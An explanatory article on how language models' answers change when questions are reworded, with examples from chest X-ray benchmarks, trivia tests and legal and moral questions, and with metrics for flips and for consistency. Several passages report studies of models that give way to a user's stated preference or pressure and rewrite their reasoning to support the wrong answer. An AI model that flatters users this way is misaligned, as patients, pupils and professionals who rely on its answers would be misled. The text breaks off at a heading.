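# Accuracy and consistency under rephrasing when language models are used in safety, health care and education

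## Accuracy, consistency and rephrasing: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do tools that doctors, teachers and engineers now use at work. A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the question is reworded. PSF-Med, a set of test questions about chest X-rays, contains many examples. In one, MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google that takes both images and text, answered "Yes" when asked "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but "No" when asked "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" about the same X-ray. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, and "collapsed lung" is its everyday name.

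The image was the same for both questions, so one of the answers had to be wrong. A doctor who asked only the second question would have seen "No", with no sign that another wording would have produced "Yes".

### What health care, education and safety-critical work share

People use language models in similar ways in health care, education and safety-critical work (jobs in which a mistake can injure or kill, such as running a chemical plant or answering emergency calls). They ask in their own words, so a nurse may write "dyspnoea on exertion" where a patient writes that climbing stairs leaves him gasping. Often they cannot check the answer, because people who can check it have less reason to ask. They usually ask once and may then act on the answer. A patient may stay at home with chest pain, or an operator may silence an alarm. In education, the person who acts is often not the student,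 as when a teacher enters a mark that a model suggested.

These conditions hold to different degrees. A radiologist can look at the X-ray, whereas a patient reading the report at home cannot do much with the X-ray. Still, the conditions explain why a changed answer matters more in safety, health care and education than elsewhere. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) accept in *Same Question, Different Answers* that varied output can be harmless or even welcome in summaries and creative writing, but hold that many high-stakes tasks need the same output whenever the meaning is the same.

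A user who asks only once is less likely to get a right answer than one who can try several wordings and check the results. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, define the accessibility of a question, A, as the probability that a model answers it correctly under a random wording with the same meaning. The probability that at least one of k wordings succeeds is then 1 − (1 − A)^k, and the probability that all k succeed is A^k. Take a question with A = 0.8. A programmer who can test code by running it might try five wordings, and at least one will succeed 99.97% of the time. If five patients each ask once, in their own words, all five will get the right answer only 33% of the time. The choice between these two measures affects which model a buyer should prefer. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success, "at least one of five" and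 "all five" ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of the pairs.

### Accuracy, consistency and flips

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Most tests measure it with one wording of each question. A rephrasing, or paraphrase, changes the wording of a question but not its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. Consistency under rephrasing is the extent to which a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. The answer need not be right, so a program that answers "No" to everything is perfectly consistent.

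Average accuracy can stay almost the same when many individual answers change, because some go from wrong to right as others go from right to wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues asked 13 models 511 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, with several wordings of each question. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5, one of the older models, answered 52.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording. When the researchers used the most common grade across all wordings of each question, its accuracy was 52.7%. Yet the most common grade differed from the original one for 16.5% of the questions, and for 30.8% the wordings did not all receive the same grade.

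A flip is a change in the meaning of a model's answer when the same question is worded differently. A model that answers "Yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "No" to "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" has not flipped, because the two answers agree.

The two common ways to count flips can give very different numbers. The per-paraphrase flip rate is the share of rephrasings whose answer differs from the answer to the original wording. The per-question flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rephrasing changes the answer. Suppose a test has ten questions with five rephrasings each, and three of the fifty rephrasings change the answer. The per-paraphrase rate is 6%. The per-question rate is 30% if the flips fall on three different questions, and 10% if they all fall on one.

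The per-question rate also rises with the number of rephrasings tested. When MedGemma-4B answered questions about American X-rays in PSF-Med, 4.8% of rephrasings produced a flip. At least one flip occurred in 12.4% of questions with three rephrasings and 18.2% of those with five. If flips were independent, a 4.8% rate would have given about 14% and 22%, so they seem to cluster somewhat on particular questions, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different questions. A per-question rate therefore means little without the number of rephrasings, and it can't be fairly compared with a per-paraphrase rate from another test.

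### The PSF-Med benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. PSF-Med, a benchmark from SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven in the United States, contains 26,850 questions about X-rays and 92,856 rephrasings, about three and a half per question. The X-rays come from three existing collections: MIMIC-CXR from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. About four in five questions ask whether a particular finding is present. The rephrasings substitute words, rearrange the grammar, express a negation differently, or make the question slightly more or less specific.

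SAIL Lab ranks models by flips per rephrasing on the 12,791 yes/no questions in PSF-Med, two thirds of which are about the Spanish images. Flips are easy to detect in yes/no answers, but the ranking does not cover the longer replies that a chatbot gives to a patient, where an answer can shift in emphasis without reversing. In August 2026 the lab ran several general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on the 500 hardest yes/no questions from each collection. Those questions serve as a stress test, and SAIL Lab warns against comparing flip rates on them with rates on the full set.

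A model also decided which rephrasings to include. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged whether each rephrasing meant the same as the original. A model from Anthropic agreed with it on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs, and clinicians audited 1,200 pairs. This check matters because a rephrasing that alters the meaning ought to change the answer. The example of the collapsed lung is debatable. Doctors also use "lung collapse" to mean atelectasis, a loss of air from the lung tissue, and another pair in PSF-Med uses the phrase in that sense, so the second question put to MedGemma-4B was arguably ambiguous. Other pairs are less ambiguous, such as "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?", which both ask about fluid around the lung.

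### Early tests of rewording

Researchers were testing for this before ChatGPT existed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method of testing language systems that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that should not matter and counts how often the output changes, so the tester needs no list of correct answers. The paper also tested whether systems could recognise a question and its rephrasing as duplicates, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?". BERT, a Google language model, failed 69% of these cases, and its successor RoBERTa failed 25%. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested factual knowledge with 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For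 example, a model had to name a television network after both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The larger version of BERT gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of wordings. It was right on 48.1% of facts in the standard wording, but on only 29.5% in every wording. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy separately because a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 100% for consistency but 23.1% for accuracy. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't show how current ones perform, though the testing methods have dated less.

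### Same words again, a new format, a new wording

A model can give different answers to the same question for reasons unrelated to how the user phrased it. A test of rephrasing therefore has to rule out chance variation between runs and changes in the format of the prompt (the whole text the model receives, including any instructions and examples around the question).

Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers when someone submits the same wording more than once. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable option. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, which should produce the same text every time, but small differences in how the servers carry out the computation can still change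 the text. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes this remaining variation as confined to the few items where two options are almost equally probable. At higher temperatures, the answer can change wherever the most probable option is not certain.

A model can give the same answer in different words. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero. Every version was correct, and they differed in details such as variable names and comments. Counting how often a model changes its answer therefore requires comparing what the outputs mean or do, not just their text.

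Format can have very large effects. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a study of medical language models, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions changed the answer 59.1% of the time on average. These results mostly concern the people who build a product, who can choose one format and test it but cannot control how patients or pupils word their questions. A test of wording should therefore keep the format fixed, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did by keeping the answer options in their original order and rewording only the question.

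The effect of a change in wording must also be separated from chance. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues gave four models questions in seven equivalent wordings and collected five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between answers to different wordings than between repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right, so it had few correct answers that could become wrong. For Qwen-3 8B, a small Chinese model, correctness on TruthfulQA differed in 6.6% of repetitions and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. When the software always took the most probable option, repetition changed correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, and rewording in up to 16.4%.

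The gap is narrower on the hardest questions in PSF-Med. SAIL Lab (2026) put these questions to GPT-5-mini a second time in exactly the same words and compared the result with its flip rate under rephrasing:

| Origin of the X-rays | Answers that changed, same words again | Answers that changed, reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| Spain | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Vietnam | 3.0% | 5.1% |

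For the Spanish images, the difference is well within the margin of error, so rewording may have added nothing. For the American images, repetition alone changed answers about two thirds as often as rewording did. SAIL Lab ran this comparison only for GPT-5-mini and repeated each question only once, so the flip rates of the other current models on these hard questions include an unknown amount of chance variation. The cause of a wrong answer makes no difference to a patient, but it matters for prevention, because a lower temperature can reduce chance variation without changing the effect of wording.

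Some flips clearly come from the wording. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the probabilities that MedGemma-4B assigned to "Yes" and "No" before the software picked one. For one X-ray and the question "Is there pleural effusion?", "Yes" was more than 6,000 times as probable as "No". For "Is pleural fluid present?", "No" was nearly twice as probable as "Yes". Asking the same question again could easily have changed the second answer, but would almost never have changed the first.

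## How a change of wording changes a model's answer

A language model computes its answer from the exact text it receives, so rewording a question changes the computation even when the meaning stays the same. Training reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. The remaining difference can turn a "Yes" into a "No" if it is large enough compared with the original gap between the model's probabilities for the two answers.

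### From words to scores

Software splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. "Collapsed lung" might become two tokens, while a rarer word such as "pneumothorax" usually becomes several. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, which has 2,560 entries in MedGemma-4B. An X-ray is also represented as lists of numbers, in 256 extra tokens placed before the text.

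The lists then pass through a stack of layers (MedGemma-4B has 34). Each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it, so "lung" after "collapsed" ends up with different numbers from "lung" after "healthy". These numbers are the model's internal activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score for every token that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula.

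For a yes/no question, only the scores for "Yes" and "No" matter. Sadanandan and Behzadan subtract one from the other:

gap = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

The gap is positive when "Yes" is more probable and negative when "No" is. The scale is logarithmic, so each unit multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. If we count only those two answers, "Yes" has a probability of 73% at a gap of 1 and 99.8% at a gap of 6.

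### Narrow and wide gaps

Rephrasing a question raises or lowers the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". If the software always picks the more probable answer, the answer changes only when the gap crosses zero. On 158 yes/no questions about American X-rays, rewording changed MedGemma-4B's gap by an average of 1.63, enough to change the odds about fivefold. A drop of that size takes a gap of 1 to −0.63, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same drop from a gap of 6 leaves "Yes" with a probability of 98.8%, so the user sees the same answer as before.

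An answer can therefore stay the same while the model comes much closer to changing it. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B a multiple-choice question in French that required dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. With a few accents missing, the model still chose 300, but the probability of that answer had shifted. With more accents missing, it chose another option. Across six models, changed answers were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had been closest in the original text. This supports the narrow-gap explanation, but the edits were typing errors and missing accents and apostrophes, so the study did not test the explanation on rephrasing.

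The gap also explains why rewording a prompt changes more answers than repeating it does, since only rewording changes the probabilities from which the model draws its answer. When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings, the rate at which all five succeeded was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower than when all five used the same wording.

An answer can flip even when the gap is wide. In the pleural effusion example from the previous section, rewording the question moved MedGemma-4B's gap from 8.75 to −0.625, a shift nearly six times the average. A model's high confidence under one wording makes a flip less likely but does not rule it out.

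### Why equivalent wordings push the gap at all

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how much its output can change when the prompt changes. To a first approximation, the log probability of an answer changes by at most the distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, multiplied by how steeply the log probability changes with those activations. If equivalent prompts produced almost the same activations, this product would be close to zero and the wording would hardly matter.

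Liu and Chu found that a model's activations for equivalent prompts moved apart from layer to layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the distance between them grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 70 in the last. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which activations for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together over most of the layers. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because they rescaled the classifier's activations to a standard length before measuring, so no distance could exceed 2. They cannot have done this for the language model, since its distances reached 70. Activations in language models tend to grow from layer to layer, which may account for some of the increase.

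In a second, more direct experiment, Liu and Chu forced the activations for two prompts to be equal at a chosen layer. The outputs then differed less, as one would expect if the distance between activations causes the difference in outputs. However, they used twelve templates that surround a question, so their measurements apply to changes in the question itself only by analogy. They also tested only small models, with up to four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

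Most of a model's internal pattern of activations seems to survive a rephrasing. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) sorts a model's activations on mathematics problems into clusters. A reworded problem stayed in its original cluster 70% to 84% of the time in seven of the eight models tested, but only 48% of the time in the eighth, Mistral-7B. The part that changes can still be enough to shift a narrow gap between two possible answers.

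### Feature 3818 in MedGemma-4B

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked for the part of the activations that changes when MedGemma-4B flips its answer. The raw numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated things. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns called features. It is called an autoencoder because it is trained to rebuild the original numbers from those features, and sparse because it uses only a few features at a time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, and researchers can add or remove one to see what happens to the answer.

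Google DeepMind had trained the autoencoder on Gemma, the general-purpose model behind MedGemma. At layer 17, half way through the model, it had 16,384 features, used about 77 of them per token, and lost only about half a per cent of the variation in the activations. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which the model gave opposite, unambiguous answers to two very similar questions about an American X-ray. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No" in 94 cases and from "No" to "Yes" in 64. For each case, they subtracted the feature values for one wording from those for the other. Feature 3818 was regularly among those that changed most.

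They next put differently worded questions about the same image to the model and recorded how active the feature was:

| Wording | Activation of Feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there evidence of X?" | 302 to 386 |
| "Is X present?" | 280 to 340 |
| "Can you see X?" | 0 to 50 |
| "Does this show X?" | 0 to 50 |

The feature activated strongly for formal wording and weakly for casual wording. Particular words did not explain the difference. "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" produced an activation of 342, while "Any evidence of X here?" produced 68. "Is cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) present?" produced 312, while "Big heart?" produced 23. Sadanandan and Behzadan concluded that formal wording activates the feature and makes the model less likely to answer "Yes".

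To test whether the feature helps cause flips, they took the activations for the second wording, subtracted the part due to the change in Feature 3818, and let the model finish its computation. On average, this recovered 44.8% of the change in the gap between "Yes" and "No" (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.5%). It recovered more than half in 62 of the 158 cases and less than a quarter in 43. In 23 cases (15%), the model returned to its original answer. Average recovery was similar across findings, from 40% for atelectasis to 48% for an enlarged heart, so the effect does not seem specific to one disease.

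Whether a partial recovery restores the answer also depends on the gap. In the pleural effusion case, removing the change in the feature raised the gap from −0.625 to 2.0. This was only 28% of the way back to 8.75, but the gap had started just below zero, so the answer returned to "Yes". Ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average in the same case.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also repeated the procedure on 158 pairs of questions whose answers had not flipped, and the gap moved by only 0.03. This control is less informative than it sounds, because the procedure removes only the change in the feature and can have little effect where the feature hardly changed. In another set of 30 pairs whose answers had not flipped, the feature had changed in just three.

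The experiment gives good evidence that Feature 3818 affects the answer, but what the feature represents is much less certain. In their companion paper on retraining MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan reject the idea that it simply separates formal from casual wording. In that paper, "Does this show pneumothorax?" produced an activation of 296, whereas *PSF-Med* reports at most 50 for the same form of words. Questions about ruling out a finding produced exactly zero, however formal they were, so the companion paper suggests that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about absence.

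Neither reading fits the pleural effusion case. "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" are both formal questions about presence, yet the feature went from 0 to 268. Some pairs even contradict the first reading. For example, "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" gave 0 and "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" gave 185. The feature responds to some aspect of phrasing, but no one has yet reliably identified which.

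The analysis covers one model and one layer, and more than half of the average change in the gap remained after the removal. Other features also contribute, since switching off any one of the five that changed most reduced flips by 18% to 31%. The way the model uses the image may matter too. On 200 Spanish X-rays where radiologists had marked the abnormality, the model directed 41% less of its attention to the marked area when its answer flipped. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model relies on, but a model that made little use of the image would be more affected by the wording.

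How far the finding extends to other models is also unclear. Whether one model changed its answer to a reworded question was only weakly related to whether another did, with an average correlation of 0.07. A hospital that finds out which wordings change one product's answers therefore learns little about which wordings will change another's.

### Which rewordings change the most answers

Some kinds of rewording cause many more flips than others. Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted the rephrasings in PSF-Med by type and found the same order in all the models they tested:

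| Type of rewording | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different framing of presence | "Is there X?" becomes "Can X be identified?" | 25–35% |
| Sentence restructuring | Clauses change order | 10–15% |
| Synonym | "Cardiomegaly" becomes "enlarged heart" | 6–8% |

The differences between types of rewording were larger than those between most models. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 39.4% for framing, 8.3% for restructuring and 7.7% for synonyms. Framing is therefore clearly highest, while restructuring and synonyms may be nearly equal. MedGemma-4B also has a figure for changes in register (the level of formality), 18.7%, between those for framing and restructuring.

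Framing is also the type of rephrasing for which it is hardest to show that the meaning stayed the same. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the rephrasings that used negation, judging that they changed the meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan removed pairs with reversed meanings, but the framing pairs that pass such a filter are still less certain to be equivalent than pairs that differ only by a synonym.

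The overall similarity of two questions barely helps predict whether the model's answer will flip. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs whose answers flipped averaged 0.966 and the other pairs averaged 0.969, so testers cannot find risky rewordings just by picking those that differ most from the original.

Negation has large effects outside medicine as well. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, each with nine forms of the question. The models had to judge whether a term covered a particular case, as a court might when interpreting a document. Adding a negation to a question that asked for agreement shifted the share of "covered" judgements by 44 percentage points in a version of Llama-70B trained only on general text. The shift was 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions, so that training evidently did not reduce the sensitivity to negation.

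### Sentence patterns that stand in for subjects

Some of this sensitivity comes from the text a model learns from. If questions about one subject usually have the same grammatical form, the model can learn to treat the form itself as a clue to the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Where is Paris located?", to which the right answer is "France". A model that has learned to link the pattern with countries may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

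Shaib and colleagues tested the idea in a controlled experiment. They further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly published model, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact always appeared in its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts in the familiar pattern, in a pattern from another subject, and in several altered versions. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in the other subject's pattern. When antonyms reversed the meaning of the familiar sentence, it still gave the answer from training 93% of the time.

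Ordinary changes to wording and grammar reduced the smallest model's accuracy the most, from 93% to 53%. The largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. Nonsense sentences produced the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so the Paris example is not typical.

The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link when the training set is designed to contain one. It is harder to tell how often ordinary training creates one. Shaib and colleagues looked for such links in existing models, using publicly available sets of training instructions. On a task that sorts tweets by mood, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% in familiar patterns to 36% in unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise, so some drop was likely whatever the cause. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could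 not confirm whether OpenAI had used those instructions in training. They tested no reasoning models.

If ordinary training does produce the link, patients would be at a disadvantage. Medical text contains many questions written in the grammar of clinicians and exam writers, and a patient's question would lack the clue that this familiar grammar gives the model. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the difference between formal and casual wording in PSF-Med.

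### Questions that seek agreement

People often word a question in a way that reveals the answer they hope for. "This rash is harmless, right?" and "Is this rash harmless?" have the same correct answer. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, changed yes/no questions in four ways: with synonyms, antonyms, expressions that seek agreement, and stronger expressions of that kind. Many models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question sought agreement. Antonyms made answers particularly inconsistent.

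Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias in the opposite direction. He gave five models legal texts and compared a neutral choice, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void", with a yes/no question about the same clause. In English, the yes/no form made all five models favour the negative option more. GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form and answered "No" 2,145 times in the yes/no form. When Braun asked whether the models *disagreed*, so that "No" stood for the other option, four of the five still favoured "No", so they seemed to favour the word itself. In German and Polish he found no consistent direction.

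The studies conflict partly because they compare different changes in wording. Braun replaced a choice between two options with a yes/no question, while Takayama and colleagues added a request for agreement to questions that were already yes/no. A larger study suggests that the exact form of the request also matters. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether Luna was a better name for a cat than Willow. The models agreed 48% of the time when asked "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

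Adding "right?" tended to make older models agree slightly more, but it makes many newer ones agree less. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same newer models still agreed more when a user plainly stated a preference. Parikh interprets this to mean that they respond to the construction "…, right?" and not to the wish behind it. A safety test that used only that phrase would pass models that still give way to a hesitant user.

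The size of the effect also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", which drew 71% agreement, the "right?" wording lowered agreement by 17 points on average and did not raise it significantly in any model. Parikh's questions have no correct answers, so they measure how wording shifts an answer but not how often that shift would make a correct factual answer wrong. The shift should matter most where the evidence for "Yes" and "No" is nearly balanced, because a small change could then reverse the answer.

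Takayama and colleagues found some of this behaviour in models that had learned only from general text and had not yet been trained to be helpful, and concluded that later training does not fully remove it. In the open models whose training stages Parikh could compare, later training made it stronger. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference grew from 19 to 42 points when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

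### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the final gap depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. Two wordings that lead to the same reasoning should get the same answer, but a change of wording can also change the reasoning. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) takes one chain of reasoning and compares the scores of its tokens under the original question and under a rephrasing. The tokens whose scores differ most are candidates for the steps that lead to later errors. A long chain contains many small choices, and a rephrasing could change any choice where the gap is narrow, along with the reasoning that follows.

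Reasoning generally makes models more dependable. On tasks that people find easy, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measured the share of task families in which a model succeeded four times out of four. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, this share rose from 8.0% with minimal reasoning to 44.7% with high reasoning, and low reasoning was enough for most of the gain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a similar benefit for factual questions in models trained to reason, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In Gemma 3, the family to which MedGemma-4B belongs, an instruction to think step by step made correct answers less steady. Neither result isolates the effect of rephrasing, but together they suggest that asking a model to reason cannot replace training it to do so.

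Few studies directly compare models with and without reasoning under rephrasing, and those that do are small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models in both modes on ten pairs of equivalent moral questions. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs in each mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matches to nine when reasoning was on, which could easily be chance. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) found that DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the steadiest models under rephrasing, and judged that the design of reasoning and alignment training mattered more than size. They used 200 opinion questions with five rephrasings each, but because they compared different models, their results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences between the models.

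Reasoning offers less protection when the wording puts pressure on the model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) took questions about images that five models had answered correctly and added several kinds of pressure from the user, each in four wordings. When the models gave in and changed their answers, their written reasoning changed to match. A doctor or teacher who checks such an answer by reading the reasoning may find a coherent argument for the wrong conclusion.

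## Why accuracy and consistency have to be judged together

A test with one wording per question shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether rewording the questions changes which ones it gets wrong. Two models with the same score can differ completely in this respect, which affects who receives wrong answers and how those answers could be found.

### Two models that are 90% accurate

Two hypothetical models, one steady and one erratic, each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly. The steady model is always right on the same 90 of every 100 questions, however they are worded, and always wrong on the other 10. The erratic model has a 90% chance of being right on any question, independently for each wording.

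| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Right under one wording | 90% | 90% |
| Right under all five wordings | 90% | 59% (0.9^5) |
| Two wordings get different answers | 0% | 18% |
| Wrong under both of two wordings | 10% | 1% |
| Most common of five answers is right | 90% | 99% |

A user who asks one question is equally likely to get a wrong answer from either model. If ten people ask each of the 100 questions, both models give about 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. The steady model's wrong answers are all on the same ten questions, so if one of those questions is about a particular drug interaction, everyone who asks about that interaction gets a wrong answer. The erratic model gives a wrong answer to about one in ten of the people who ask each question.

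Rewording a question and asking it again helps a user judge whether the answer is right only with the erratic model. Its two answers disagree 18% of the time, which alerts the user to a possible error, and when they agree they are right in 81 cases out of 82. The steady model always gives the same answer twice, so both answers are still wrong 10% of the time, and the user may feel more confident in them.

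An auditor with an answer key will prefer the steady model. Testing one wording per question is enough to find the ten questions it gets wrong, and the developer can then correct or block them. The same test of the erratic model also finds about ten failures, but a second test with new wordings would find a different ten. An auditor without an answer key will prefer the erratic model, because inconsistent answers reveal that some are wrong. Over five wordings, it gives mixed answers to 41% of questions, while the steady model's answers never vary. The erratic model's errors are also easier to repair, since taking the most common of five answers removes nearly all of them.

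Real models fall between the two. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in the original wording, 58.5% under every wording and 85.7% under at least one. So success depended on the wording for about 27% of the questions, as with the erratic model. The model failed under every wording on another 14% (either with a wrong answer or by not attempting one), as the steady model does on its ten bad questions.

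### Steady totals, changing answers

A model's total score on an exam reveals little about its individual answers, as a study of three older models shows. In *Performance of large language models*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested each model five times on 335 multiple-choice questions from a study guide for trainee radiation oncologists. They collected the answers between August and December 2023, so the results don't describe current models. They pasted each question into the model's website in the same words each time and started a new chat for every question.

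GPT-4's total scores were similar across five attempts (272, 274, 274, 269 and 270), but it chose the same option every time on only 265 questions (79%), which the totals alone would not reveal. Between the third and fourth attempts, its score fell by five, but 37 answers changed: 18 went from right to wrong, 13 from wrong to right, and 6 from one wrong option to another. GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 on every attempt, yet it gave five identical answers on only 203 questions.

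Llama-2, an open model from Meta, was slightly more consistent than GPT-4, giving the same answer all five times on 273 questions. Its lowest score was 171, so it was right all five times on at most 171 questions. It therefore gave the same wrong answer all five times on at least 102 questions, or 30% of the exam.

This experiment measured variation between runs, and the companies may also have updated their models during those months. But rewording can have the same effect, as it did for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. The most extreme case Faghih and colleagues found on that test was Qwen-3 1.7B. Its accuracy stayed at 16.9% while its grades changed on 23.1% of the questions.

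### What a disagreement proves

Changed answers do provide some information about accuracy, even without an answer key. Suppose that a question has one right answer and a model gives different answers to two wordings of it. At least one of those answers must be wrong. If the two wordings disagree on a share d of all questions, then the error rates under the two wordings, e₁ and e₂, must add up to at least d. The average error is therefore at least half of d:

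(e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ d / 2

For yes/no questions, the average error is exactly d/2 plus the share of questions that the model gets wrong under both wordings. This is 9% + 1% for the erratic model and 0% + 10% for the steady model. With more than two options, the model can also give two different wrong answers, which adds to the error.

The bound can be useful when nobody knows the right answers. In August 2026, SAIL Lab reported that RadFM, a medical image model, changed its answer on 54.7% of rephrasings of questions about the Vietnamese X-rays in PSF-Med. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a flip rate of 50%. RadFM's rate proves an average error of at least 27%, without anyone having to check its answers against the X-rays. In 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied similar reasoning to forecasts, which nobody can check until the events happen. It found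 that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters and concluded that their forecasts were unreliable, whatever the outcomes turned out to be. Variation between answers to identically worded questions accounted for less than 20% of the large discrepancies between rephrasings.

The bound holds only if the two wordings mean the same thing. If 3% of the rephrasings in a test ask something slightly different, up to three percentage points of d may be legitimate changes of answer. The bound also fails for questions with no single right answer, such as what to name a cat.

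Even when these conditions hold, the bound can be far below the true error. GPT-4 changed 11% of its answers between its third and fourth attempts at the radiation biology exam, which implies an average error of at least 5.5%, but the error measured against the answer key was 19%. For the Spanish X-rays in PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that MedGemma-4B flipped on 13.1% of rephrasings and was 59.0% accurate. The flip rate implies an error of at least about 7%, but the actual error was 41%. Since so few answers changed, the model must have been wrong under both wordings in at least roughly 28% of cases.

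### Why agreement proves nothing

A low flip rate does not guarantee high accuracy. A model with a flip rate of zero can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, because it can repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a check of this kind can establish about pairs of models that judge the same claims. They gave the models opposing claims, such as one that 61 is smaller than 72 and another that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is also wrong, but its answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues proved that, without labels, the share of opposing pairs in which both models accept both claims is the highest possible lower bound on their shared error.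 They then tested 15 open models, correcting for the models' general tendency to say yes. Contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted.

Their formula for errors that two models share also works for two wordings. If a model has the same error rate e under both wordings of a yes/no question, then

d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent, as in the erratic model, and 1 when they always fall on the same questions, as in the steady model. A flip rate of 5% would fit a model with independent errors that is wrong 2.6% of the time. It would also fit a model that is wrong 40% of the time with a correlation of about 0.9. The flip rate alone cannot separate the two, but a measurement of accuracy can.

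### Evidence of consistent errors

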